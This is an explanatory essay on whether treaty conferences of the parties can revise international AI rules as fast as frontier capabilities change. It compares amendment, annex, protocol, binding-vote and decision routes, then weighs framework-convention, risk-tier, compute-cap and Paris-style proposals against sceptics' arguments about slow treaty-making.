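# Can treaty conferences revise AI rules as fast as AI capabilities change?

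## How a treaty's conference changes what states must do

A conference of the parties, or COP, is the regular meeting of all the parties to a treaty, which are mostly states but can include bodies such as the European Union. It reviews how the treaty is working and decides on changes. Some treaties call it a meeting of the parties or a conference of states parties. The best-known example is the yearly United Nations climate conference, but treaties on tobacco, corruption, cluster munitions and endangered species have similar bodies. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, included one in its framework convention on artificial intelligence. *The Conference of the Parties*, a Council of Europe publication, describes that body's task as advancing both the treaty's implementation and its "modernisation".

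Keeping AI rules up to date is the difficult part. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, changes within months, while governments designed the procedures for changing treaties partly to protect themselves from duties they never agreed to. Whether a conference of the parties (COP) could revise AI rules in time therefore depends first on its legal powers, which vary considerably from treaty to treaty.

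### Who does the work, and why states set it up

COPs are fairly recent. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, traces them to the environmental agreements that followed the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference. Rioseco (2023), in *Conferences of the Parties beyond international environmental law*, finds that the name first appeared in CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species. Rioseco also counts at least ten COPs in non-environmental treaties adopted since 2000.

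Most COPs meet every one or two years. Some meet less often, such as that of the Ramsar Convention on wetlands, which met in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008. Each party normally has one vote. A president, usually a minister or senior diplomat from the host country, chairs the session, runs the private consultations and judges when a text is ready for adoption. The COP elects a small group of delegates, called the bureau, which helps the president during the session and may act for the COP between sessions. A permanent secretariat prepares documents, organises meetings and collects national reports. Subsidiary bodies handle finance, compliance or scientific advice. Some include every party, while others consist of a few states or of experts serving in a personal capacity.

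Ordinarily, only the full conference, and none of these organs, can change what a party must do. A proposal that is ready a month after one session therefore has to wait for the next, unless the parties call an extraordinary meeting.

Without a COP or a standing international organisation, states would have to convene a diplomatic conference whenever a rule needed changing, and agree each time on who attends and what procedure to follow. A standing organisation would avoid this but is harder to create. Churchill and Ulfstein (2000), in *Autonomous Institutional Arrangements in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describe COPs as more than a series of diplomatic conferences but less than a traditional organisation. COPs were intended partly to adapt to new knowledge. The Institute of International Law's *Status and Functions of the Conferences or Meetings of Parties* (2025), a resolution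 by a body of international lawyers, links the importance of COPs to the need to respond to "continuing advances in science and technology".

A COP often comes with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims, principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later instruments. *Borrowing the Rulebook* (Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch, 2026), a study of what a planned UN tax convention could learn from the climate talks, explains that this form lets states agree on general commitments early and keep negotiating the rest. It cites a report on tax cooperation in which the UN Secretary-General thought the form best for subjects that lack political consensus on binding measures and that will evolve substantially. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But a framework convention postpones the hard bargaining, and states must still take each detailed duty through one of the procedures below.

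### Five ways to lower one limit

Suppose 120 states have joined a convention on lorane, an imaginary industrial solvent. The convention caps each party's output at 1,000 tonnes a year. The parties meet every November, and anyone who wants to change the rules must circulate the proposed text six months before the meeting. In January, new measurements show that the cap should be 500 tonnes. For comparison, suppose also that the drafters allowed five ways to change the cap.

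| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Months from evidence to effect | How a state escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | The conference, then 40 states by ratification | Only the states that join | 67 | It does not join |
| Amendment | The conference, then 90 parties by ratification | Only the parties that ratify | 49 | It does not ratify |
| Annex change with tacit acceptance | Three-quarters of the parties voting | Every party that does not object in time | 16 | It objects within six months |
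| Binding vote | Two-thirds of the parties voting | All 120 parties | 13 | It leaves the treaty |
| COP decision | All parties, by consensus | Usually nobody, in law | 10 | It ignores the decision |

The months are as imaginary as the solvent, but real treaties contain the steps behind them.

A protocol is a separate treaty under the framework convention, with its own duties and sometimes its own institutions. In the lorane example, the parties agree in November only to start negotiating one. They adopt a text after two years of talks, but adoption creates no duty. Each state must still ratify the text, which means consenting to be bound by it, often after a vote in its parliament. The fortieth ratification comes 30 months later and the protocol takes effect 90 days after that, but 80 parties are still free to produce 1,000 tonnes. Under the tobacco treaty, as Rioseco describes, the COP can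 adopt a protocol by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails, but the protocol likewise binds only those who join it.

An amendment changes the text of the convention. It can move faster because nobody has to design a new treaty. The lorane parties replace one number with another and adopt the change in November, ten months after the evidence. States must then ratify again. Ninety of the 120 parties must accept the amendment, which takes three years here, and the lower cap applies 90 days later. Fitzmaurice finds that virtually every COP can adopt amendments of this kind, and that states must afterwards ratify them. Until the last government ratifies, two different limits apply under the same treaty.

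An annex is a list or technical schedule that accompanies a treaty, and drafters often make it easier to amend than the main text. They usually do this through tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a set date. If the 1,000-tonne cap is in an annex, the parties to the lorane treaty vote to change it in November, the secretariat notifies governments, and six months later the new cap binds every party that has not objected. No parliament can delay the change by leaving it off the agenda, and everyone knows the starting date in advance.

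The effect of an objection depends on the treaty. Under CITES, a party that enters a reservation to the listing of a species exempts only itself. Under some shipping treaties, objections from a third of the member states stop the change for everyone. Political pressure may also deter a state from using its formal right to object. Wiersema (2009) recalls in *The New International Law-Makers* that Japan gave up a planned reservation on the African elephant, apparently for fear of losing the chance to host the next CITES conference. A state that becomes bound by default may still be unable to comply. After the first package of changes to the convention on safety at sea, in 1981, Brazil told the International Maritime Organization that it was having difficulty complying and submitted its own timetable. Fitzmaurice cites this case among the drawbacks of binding states by default.

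When a vote is binding, a large enough majority changes the obligations of every party, and those that voted against have no right to object. The members of the Montreal Protocol can use such a vote to adjust the phase-out schedule of an ozone-depleting substance that is already controlled. The lorane cap falls three months after the November session, and a government that refuses the lower cap must withdraw from the whole convention. This power is rare, and Fitzmaurice knew of no environmental agreement besides the Montreal Protocol that grants it so explicitly. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025), by Sebastián Rioseco and Tejas Rao, identifies the new agreement on biodiversity in the high seas as another whose COP can take legally binding decisions.

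A COP decision is a resolution or guideline that the conference adopts at its meeting. In November the lorane parties "urge" one another to stay below 500 tonnes. Governments can start the next day, but any that carry on as before break no rule. The wording can be firmer. Wiersema found "shall", "should", "are encouraged" and "must" in a single CITES resolution. Although a decision can take effect immediately, agreeing on it can take years. The CITES parties began a major revision of their criteria for listing species at their November 2002 conference and finished it in June 2007, because the criteria reopened old disputes about sustainable use and how much caution to apply when the science is uncertain.

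Under all five routes, the conference schedule affects how soon a rule can change. Had the lorane measurements arrived in June, they would have missed the deadline for the November session, and the earliest possible decision would have come 17 months after they did instead of ten. When a conference meets every three years, the average wait for the next session is 18 months, not counting any delay caused by disagreement.

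### Why the quick routes carry less legal force

International law rests on consent, which each state gives separately when it ratifies a treaty or amendment. Every faster route removes or weakens that step. Governments accept this when they can opt out, as with changes to annexes, or when the result creates no legal duty, as with most decisions by a conference of the parties (COP).

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shows that a rule a conference agrees on in one session can take decades to become binding. In March 1994 its parties decided by consensus to ban exports of hazardous waste from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to all other countries. The convention had relied on information and prior consent and did not provide for a ban, and some parties questioned whether the decision bound them. The following year the conference adopted much the same ban as an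 amendment, which would bind only the states that ratified it. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, but the convention's wording left unclear which parties to count. The conference settled that only in 2011, when it decided to count the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted. The amendment took effect in December 2019, more than 25 years after the original decision.

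The Montreal adjustment is both fast and binding, which makes it look like an exception, but states consented to that power in advance, when they joined the protocol. They limited its scope to get both speed and legal force. Churchill and Ulfstein explain that adjustments may alter the targets and timetable for cutting production and consumption, while any other change needs an amendment.

### Consensus and voting

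Most COPs try to decide by consensus, meaning adoption without a formal objection, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Whether consensus differs from unanimity is disputed, and this affects how much power a single objector has. The climate talks have never formally adopted their rules of procedure. They apply draft rules instead, leaving out the one on majority voting. According to *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023), many read consensus there as the absence of any expressed opposition, which gives each of more than 190 countries a de facto veto and makes it hard to go beyond what the least willing will accept. This reading also gives the outcome unusual legitimacy, because no country can be ignored.

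Other treaties allow a vote when consensus fails. The Ramsar parties can pass resolutions by simple majority, and the tobacco parties can decide matters of substance by a three-quarters majority. If all 120 parties to the lorane convention voted, a three-quarters rule would raise the number of states needed to block a change from one to 31. Fitzmaurice suggests that simply having the option of a binding vote can help parties reach consensus, presumably because a lone objector who expects to lose has a reason to bargain.

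Majority voting speeds up adoption, but a state that loses the vote can usually still refuse consent. The largest producer of lorane, for example, could decline to ratify an amendment or object to an annex. The minority's duties change faster only when the vote is binding, which is rare.

### Whether conferences make law

Lawyers have argued for a quarter of a century about what COPs are doing when they pass decisions. Churchill and Ulfstein started much of the debate by treating COPs as bodies with lawmaking powers of their own, to which the law of international organisations should apply. They note that some writers call a power legislative if the majority can bind a minority that cannot opt out, and quasi-legislative if the minority can object. By that test, the binding vote is legislative and the annex procedure is quasi-legislative.

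The legal status of ordinary COP decisions is harder to settle. Jutta Brunnée, whose work on the climate treaties Wiersema discusses, calls what happens there "de facto law-making". She sees law as growing through continuous dealings between states, with formal consent only one part of the process. Wiersema thinks that whether a decision is law is the wrong question. She argues that most decisions mean little apart from their treaty, but that they "thicken" the duties already in it. The Ramsar parties, for example, began with criteria for protecting wetlands that centred on waterfowl. Through successive resolutions, they added fish, other species and a site's place in a river basin, without amending the treaty's sparse text on the subject. Scott, in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law*, takes the more conservative view that such innovations stretch the law but do not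 depart significantly from state consent.

Interpreting a treaty can add to what states must do. A European protocol on sulphur pollution required the parties to cut emissions by at least 30 per cent by 1993. The treaty's governing body later read this as a duty to keep emissions at or below that level afterwards, and Fitzmaurice reports that this reading had a serious effect on which states it found in breach. But the treaty's wording limits how it can be interpreted. If the lorane convention had capped output at "a safe level", a COP decision setting that level at 500 tonnes would carry real weight. The same decision would carry very little weight against a written figure of 1,000 tonnes, because 500 is not a possible reading of 1,000. The original drafting therefore largely determines how much interpretation, the quickest route, can achieve.

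The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, strengthened the case for giving COP decisions legal weight in its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*. As Rioseco and Rao set out, the court accepted two main ways for a decision to have legal effect: the treaty may expressly authorise it, or the decision may amount to a later agreement among the parties about what the treaty means. The court relied on the second to treat 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, whose text refers to "pursuing efforts" towards that figure. It did not explain how to recognise such an agreement in other cases. A month later, the Institute of International Law held in a resolution that lawyers can identify the legal effects of COP decisions only case by case.

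Giving COP decisions more legal weight may slow them down, since they are fast partly because governments believe they will have few consequences for them. Rioseco and Rao point out that states have sometimes let a text through to avoid halting a negotiation, without agreeing to all of it. If judges may later treat that silence as agreement, delegates have reason to argue over wording they would once have let pass. Rioseco and Rao therefore expect longer debates.

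For AI rules, the relevant measure is revision time, the number of months between evidence that a rule needs changing and the date the changed rule becomes binding. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes half the time. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on the largely software tasks that the evaluation group METR reported on in November 2026. The question is whether any of these procedures can make revision time short enough for systems improving at that rate.

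## The view that a conference built for revision can keep pace

People who want an AI treaty with a conference of the parties (COP) mostly accept that existing treaties change slowly. They think better drafting could prevent much of the delay, because states can write into a new treaty which rules they will revisit and when.

The idea has reached governments, though the more detailed designs come from lawyers and policy researchers. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework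 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), co-led by people at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, lists slow rule-making among the problems to solve. It recommends periodic reviews of AI safety standards and a UN platform that could gradually build up states' obligations through conventions.

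### Agreeing first and specifying later

The usual alternative to a framework convention is a series of separate treaties, each regulating one problem in detail as negotiators understand it at the time. Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that this "piecemeal" approach is a problem because states find multilateral treaties very hard to amend. If states rush through a detailed AI treaty under pressure, its rules could stay in place for decades.

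Under a framework convention, states first accept broad but binding commitments, then negotiate protocols, such as one on AI safety and model evaluation, once they know more about what the systems can do. Villalobos and Maas connect this to the Collingridge dilemma: governments can still control a technology early on but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it is hard to control. Starting with a general treaty lets states act early without committing to detailed rules they may regret. The first climate COP is a precedent for acting early. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris*, countries there rejected earlier efforts as inadequate although a strong scientific consensus was still years away.

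Villalobos and Maas also make a political argument for a common convention. Without one, they think, the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. China might then bring countries of the Global South into another treaty that stressed sharing the benefits of AI. A broad convention could include both groups and would assure every party a place in later negotiations. This also affects speed, since two rival treaties would need two sets of revisions and could diverge.

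Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have drawbacks. Vague duties set a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but other governments may do only the minimum. Some states may ratify the convention and then refuse the protocols that contain its specific obligations. Protocols can also take many years. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The two protocols to the biodiversity convention that they cite took 10 and 21 years. Their one fast example is the Montreal Protocol, which took effect four months after its parent convention on the ozone layer. They also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that needing a framework convention is a sign of political stalemate, so states should expect the protocols to be difficult too.

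Villalobos and Maas doubt that it would be safe to begin with general duties alone, because AI risks may be more immediate than those of climate change, or the harm harder to repair. They therefore prefer a hybrid convention that would cover most international AI issues, with specific duties where states already agree and general commitments elsewhere. It could ban the development or deployment of highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse on a wide scale. An international institution would check compliance from the start. If states would not accept full verification, the treaty could include a basic system for the COP to develop without a new protocol. It could also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and make access to markets or to AI benefits depend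 on compliance.

The hybrid would put some strong rules in place on the first day, which is an advantage over the climate model, but it would do less to help revise them. A deadline can make states negotiate without ensuring that they agree. The specific duties would also be in the convention itself, which is usually the hardest part of a treaty to change. For example, AI systems are improving at long tasks month by month, so someone would have to keep deciding where the ban on systems that plan over long periods begins. Villalobos and Maas let the COP refine verification but do not give it a similar power over the bans. Their example of an earlier hybrid is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, whose export ban took more than 25 years to become binding. Drafters could make revision easier by putting the definitions in an annex that changes by tacit acceptance, though Villalobos and Maas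 do not propose one.

### A limit on risk instead of a limit on machines

A second design is meant to reduce how often the treaty needs changing. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a short convention with a shared objective, a set of principles and a COP. Their paper comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. They suggest leaving most other institutions to separate protocols so that states can agree on the convention quickly. They sketch nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and want an early one to deal with risks to public safety and security. A core group of states could adopt that protocol first, although it should eventually apply everywhere.

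This safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- **Negligible risk:** no common international restrictions.
- **Manageable risk:** developers and users need a licence. National authorities could issue it, but under common global standards, which might include outside safety evaluations and protection against theft of the model.
- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system. This is meant to stop rival companies or countries from cutting corners on safety.
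- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control methods exist.

A council would make the political decisions, including where each tier begins, and could amend the protocol. A scientific commission would continuously assess the risk of different types of models. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

Suppose the council allowed licensed development only where the yearly chance of a global catastrophe was below one in 10,000, which Cass-Beggs and colleagues give as a typical limit for severe core damage at a nuclear plant. If new tests then showed that a type of model in the licensed tier was more dangerous than previously thought, the commission would raise its assessment and the model would move up a tier, where only the joint laboratory may run it. The states would not have to change the limit, and no parliament would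 have to ratify anything. A type of model could also move down a tier if better safety methods made it less risky.

The weak point of this design is measuring risk. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that methods for assessing these risks are still at an early stage, and they propose that regulators use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range when scientists disagree. That would let the rules respond before the science settled, but governments with large AI companies would have strong reasons to dispute the range. It is also unclear whether a new assessment would take effect by itself. The commission's functions include advising the council and agency, which suggests that one of them would still have to act. Much of the design's speed also comes from other bodies, while the full conference would mainly guide negotiations on protocols.

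### A number the parties expect to lower

Under the compute cap, the conference itself has a much more direct job. A compute threshold is a rule that applies once training a model uses a set amount of computation, which is easier to measure than danger. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with two such thresholds, counted in floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. States would prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those trained with between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. They would also prohibit human-level and superhuman AI, however little computation it took.

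The parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty took effect to review the upper threshold, and would meet at least once a year after that. Miotti and Wasil expect both thresholds to need lowering. Computation is only a proxy for what a system can do, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less of it. New ways of prompting a finished model can have a similar effect. A fixed cap would therefore permit increasingly dangerous systems.

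To see how fast, suppose that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. The rate is only an illustration. After *t* years, the cap that holds ability constant is:

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

That gives about 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year and 3.7 × 10²² after three. If the parties lowered the cap every year on schedule, it would never be more than three times too high, but it would be 27 times too high if they did not change it for three years.

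A conference is most likely to keep up when it is revising a rule like this. When they signed, the parties would already know which number had to change, in which direction and why. They could even write a yearly reduction into the treaty, so that the cap fell unless they voted to stop it.

Miotti and Wasil did not go that far. Their treaty has the parties "review" the thresholds and "discuss possible changes", but it has no voting rule or amendment procedure. Parties would presumably have to ratify each cut like any other amendment, and could end up with different caps. An international agency would eventually adjust the thresholds, but the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating one. The treaty could take effect quickly, 60 days after the second state ratified it, but that is little evidence of how quickly a hundred states could agree on a lower cap.

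Each reduction could also outlaw existing systems, because the ban covers possession and use as well as development, and the draft makes no exception for them. If the cap fell from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ operations, a system that a company had lawfully trained with 5 × 10²³ would become illegal. A government could support a falling cap and still oppose the next cut because it would shut down a product in wide use.

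Proposed treaties differ on how often the parties should meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another proposed treaty, schedules a conference every three years, though its commentary says the interval may need to be shorter. On the illustrative figures above, a three-year interval would produce the 27-fold error.

### Letting each state set its own commitments

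The Paris Agreement on climate change lets each party set its own contribution instead of bargaining over it collectively, but each new contribution must go further than the last. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) calls this "pledge and review" and says states switched to it after failing for 20 years to agree on binding emission targets. All parties must submit new pledges every five years, but a government may strengthen its own at any time, without a vote at the treaty conference or ratification by anyone else. Under a similar AI treaty, a state could raise its testing requirements as soon as it saw evidence of a new danger.

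Self-set targets also attract more members. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* notes that the Paris Agreement has more than 190 parties, while the Kyoto Protocol's collectively negotiated targets probably put off some large polluters, including the United States. But parties to the Paris Agreement have no legal duty to meet their pledges. States can promise little and rely on the efforts of others, and those with poor records may hesitate to criticise weak pledges. The article adds that temperatures have continued to rise, and that most experts who compare AI with climate recommend a scientific body for AI, like the climate panel, instead of a treaty.

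Supporters of an AI version of the Paris Agreement usually want something stricter than the original. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* starts from the view that neither imposed goals nor complete freedom to set goals has worked. It proposes voluntary commitments with shared goals and peer accountability, arranged in layers for different uses of AI and introduced in phases. In *What AI Governance Demands* (2026), Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, draws on nuclear non-proliferation to argue that commitments need testing, limits and verification where states do not trust one another. Her essay, also published in Pearls and Irritations as *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, calls for common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny and compulsory incident reporting. Technical and political bodies would regularly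 review and strengthen these measures.

These additions make the agreement more demanding, but they also bring back the need for collective decisions, which pledges were supposed to avoid. One government can tighten its own testing rules in a few months, but it cannot change the common definition of a frontier model by itself. If every state used its own definition, nobody could compare the pledges. The Paris model could therefore speed up changes to national rules, but changing the shared thresholds would still require a collective decision.

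### What must be true for a conference to keep up

The proposals are much clearer about what should change than about how states would decide to change it.

| Proposal | What would change | Who would change it | Vote required | How often | Other points left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | Verification rules and new protocols | The COP for verification; states that join for protocols | Not specified | Possible deadlines for protocols; otherwise not specified | Who could revise the bans |
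| CIGI safety protocol (Cass-Beggs and colleagues) | Tiers, risk assessments and licensing standards | Council, commission and agency respectively | Not specified | Assessments continuously; otherwise not specified | Whether a new assessment binds at once |
| Compute cap (Miotti and Wasil) | Two compute thresholds | Yearly conference at first, later an agency | Not specified | Review at least yearly | When a change takes effect; what happens to existing systems |
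| Paris-style agreement (Palacio) | Commitments and common thresholds | States, with technical and political bodies | Not specified | "Regularly" | Which bodies decide, and what consequences they could impose |

The missing voting rules matter most, because frequent meetings do not shorten ratification, which caused most of the delay to the lorane amendment. A yearly AI conference would have the same problem unless states agreed, when they joined, to be bound by later changes of a defined kind, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. They would have to agree without knowing which of their companies' products a future threshold might prohibit.

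The original treaty would also have to contain rules worth updating. Villalobos and Maas find common ground in UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. A government gives up very little by supporting that phrase, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a ban with inspections. The Harvard International Review article suggests that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate change. If they joined only after specific duties were removed from the treaty, those duties would have to be added in the second step of the process, at the speed of earlier protocols.

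Supporters must also assume that most revisions will be of a kind the drafters foresaw, such as lowering a cap or moving a model up a tier. But if developers made systems more capable mainly by using more computation to run them after training, a cap on training computation would miss the change however often the parties lowered it. The parties would need a different rule, and probably a new protocol.

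Finally, the evidence would have to arrive early enough for a scheduled meeting to be useful. Miotti and Wasil partly allow for sudden dangers by requiring each state to prepare and test plans for halting a training run or withdrawing access to a model. If those plans worked, the conference could concentrate on slower trends, but if they failed, a dangerous system could stay in use for months before the parties met, even with a well-designed yearly review.

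## The view that treaty conferences will always lag

Sceptics doubt that better drafting would make treaty conferences much faster. They think the delay comes from getting many governments with different interests to agree, which every treaty conference has to do. They expect that a conference on AI would spend its sessions writing rules for systems that developers had already replaced.

Lawyers call the general difficulty the pacing problem. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, says it arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The complaint predates AI and applies to parliaments as well as treaties. President Kennedy told American scientists in 1963 that each of their major inventions forced politicians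 to invent an institution to cope with it. *Toward the Agile and Comprehensive International Governance of AI* predicts that traditional regulation of such technologies will produce either no rules or bad ones, because rushed rules will probably be obsolete "by the time the ink dries".

### How one delay leads to the next

The argument starts from the claim that when nearly 200 states must reach consensus on a long agenda, each item can take years. *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, uses the UN's cybersecurity talks as its example. They began in 1998, and by the essay's account states took until 2015 to establish that international law, including the law of war, applies in cyberspace. Meanwhile, cyberattacks hit power grids, nuclear facilities and election systems, and most went unpunished. The talks deadlocked in 2017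 and then split into two rival groups. The essay's author, who represented South Korea there in 2021 and 2022, recalls that delegates struggled to agree even on administrative annual reports. The talks had no treaty or COP behind them, so they are better evidence about consensus among rivals than about treaty conferences.

Agendas also tend to grow. The international AI summits began in 2023 with a single subject, safety. By February 2026, when the series reached New Delhi, there were seven working groups on everything from jobs to economic development, according to Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. The organisers recorded 600,000 participants, as Alanoca and Okolo (2026) note in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*

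Once rules exist, governments and companies arrange their interests around them. Depledge (2006), in *The Opposite of Learning*, describes the climate talks as "ossifying", or losing the ability to take in new information and ideas. She blames entrenched blocs of rich and poor countries, onerous decision rules and deliberate obstruction, among other causes. A new technology can make this worse. Canfil (2026) explains in *Convergent Flexibility* that a state that leads in a technology the rules do not cover benefits from the gap, so the others have to persuade it to give up an advantage.

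The AI policy writer Anton Leicht worries about nearly the opposite. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he expects governments to change their minds repeatedly during a negotiation as they realise how much AI matters. Delegates might agree a deal on deepfakes and copyright, only for their leaders to reopen it once they see AI as a national security issue. His example is the EU's AI Act, which started as technical market regulation and almost failed when heads of government took an interest. Both accounts could be true, since a government can hold on to what an old rule protects while changing its mind about what it wants from the next one.

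Companies, meanwhile, can use the time between decisions to get around existing rules. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, observes that technology firms increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals, and that they may move to more permissive countries. Suppose an AI conference required safety tests before a company released a model to the public. A company could avoid the tests by keeping its strongest model for internal use. The parties might notice this gap by their next session, but governments that host such companies would have a reason to keep it open. If the conference took four years to close the gap, the revised rule would suit the industry as it was when the gap appeared.

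Late rules may still be better than none, and some people who accept this reasoning support an AI treaty. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wants a global framework, warned in July 2026 that AI was advancing faster than governments could measure or regulate it. In Tech Policy Press, Jared Perlo compares the AI summits with the climate conferences, which needed 21 sessions to produce the Paris Agreement. He concludes that international mechanisms do not move as fast as AI will, so states should start negotiating binding commitments at once to have a text ready when the risks become real. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) calls for a global agreement even though he thinks any standard agreed today would need revisiting within a year or two.

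### A slowdown in treaty-making

The most systematic evidence for the sceptics is a count of treaties. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, found that states deposited around 35 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the 2000s they deposited 20, and from 2011 to 2013 none. A count that also includes amendments, protocols and annexes is more relevant to revision. It fell from 109 in the 1990s to 77 in the 2000s, a drop of 29 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for new treaties alone.

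Pauwelyn and colleagues give several reasons. Treaties already cover most major subjects, and where a treaty exists, conflicting interests and burdensome procedures make further agreement very difficult. Regulators, cities, companies and campaign groups now cooperate across borders without going through foreign ministries. Knowledge also changes too quickly for a text that is meant to stay stable. Some governments officially prefer informal agreements. German ministries, for example, must check whether a non-binding understanding would be enough before they conclude a treaty.

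These counts stop in 2013 and measure how many treaties states made, not how long each one took. Pauwelyn and colleagues also treat the work of COPs as part of the move away from formal law, citing hundreds of decisions under the climate, biodiversity and ozone treaties. So the evidence of stagnation counts mainly against amendments and protocols rather than COP decisions.

Some writers want more COPs because treaty-making has stalled. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, proposes adding one to the Outer Space Treaty because a COP's guidance could develop the treaty's meaning without ratification by the US Senate. *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview, makes the same case and calls the era of treaty-making "definitely over". Krisch, in *The Dynamics of International Law Redux*, argues that international law changes often and rapidly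 in many areas despite high formal barriers. A sceptic can fairly answer that COP guidance usually lacks legal force, and that this matters more for AI than for many subjects because a company or government that ignored the guidance could gain a lead over its rivals.

### Slow by nature or badly designed

The claim that conferences are slow by nature is separate from the claim that past conferences were badly designed. A single conference that regularly made binding changes quickly would refute the first claim. Even Chesterman, who thinks major institutional change usually takes a crisis, cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action. Testing the second claim requires comparing different procedures under similar political conditions.

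Cluster munitions come close to such a comparison. In October 2006 a group of states proposed negotiating a treaty on these weapons within the UN convention on conventional weapons, which decides by consensus. Supporters of a ban then went outside that forum and adopted a separate convention in May 2008. In 2011 the older forum still failed to agree on its own protocol. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, cites this history and finds a similar pattern in the law of the sea, which kept developing partly because states avoided forums that decide only by consensus. But powerful states can stay out of the new forum, and Kravik warns that a treaty rarely has much global regulatory value if key states boycotted the negotiations.

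Kravik argues that the biggest constraint on new treaties is that the great powers cannot currently agree on binding rules. He expects few treaties with real effect until the powers' rivalry ends or settles into a new form of cooperation. Faude and Karlsrud (2025), in *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, also link the present difficulties to shifts in state power and the rise of nationalism. If they are right, political conditions could stall a well-designed conference or let a clumsy one work tolerably well.

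Some opponents of AI treaties would still object if treaties could be amended faster, because their concerns are national advantage and trust. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should not bind its AI industry at all, because rivals would cheat and no country would give inspectors the access to models and code they would need.

Canfil challenges the pacing problem, calling it "neither ubiquitous nor inevitable". The Geneva Protocol of 1925, a text of about 350 words against chemical weapons, stayed relevant through five decades of new inventions because states kept reading it broadly. The much longer Chemical Weapons Convention needed a formal amendment to cover novichok nerve agents. Canfil attributes the difference to the Protocol's general wording, which he distinguishes from vague wording. "Any AI system" is general because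 it is broad but fairly clear, while "powerful AI" is vague because nobody knows how powerful a system must be to qualify.

To test this, Canfil recruited 450 national security lawyers for a writing contest in which each wrote an opinion on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. He varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the client government badly wanted permission to use it. General wording made the lawyers more likely to reach the same restrictive reading, even when the technology was unprecedented and the client wanted the opposite answer.

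An AI treaty could use this to cover new kinds of system without amendment. But governments defending an industry have different motives from lawyers competing for a prize. Broad wording also settles only whether a rule applies, not how much testing is enough or where a compute threshold should be, and those are the parts of an AI rule most likely to go out of date.

### What sceptics would use instead

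The essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute recommends small changes to existing rules, which it calls "minimum viable progress". While the UN's general cybersecurity talks stalled, a UN forum on vehicle regulations began discussing car cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a regulation in 2020. Japan and South Korea quickly adopted it, and the forum later extended it to scooters and motorcycles. This is good evidence that governments can agree on technical rules within two years, and it weakens the claim that intergovernmental bodies are slow by nature. But the forum regulated a familiar product in an industry that already had safety standards. A frontier model can write software, advise on biology and run a business, so rules made one industry at a time could leave nobody responsible for the model itself.

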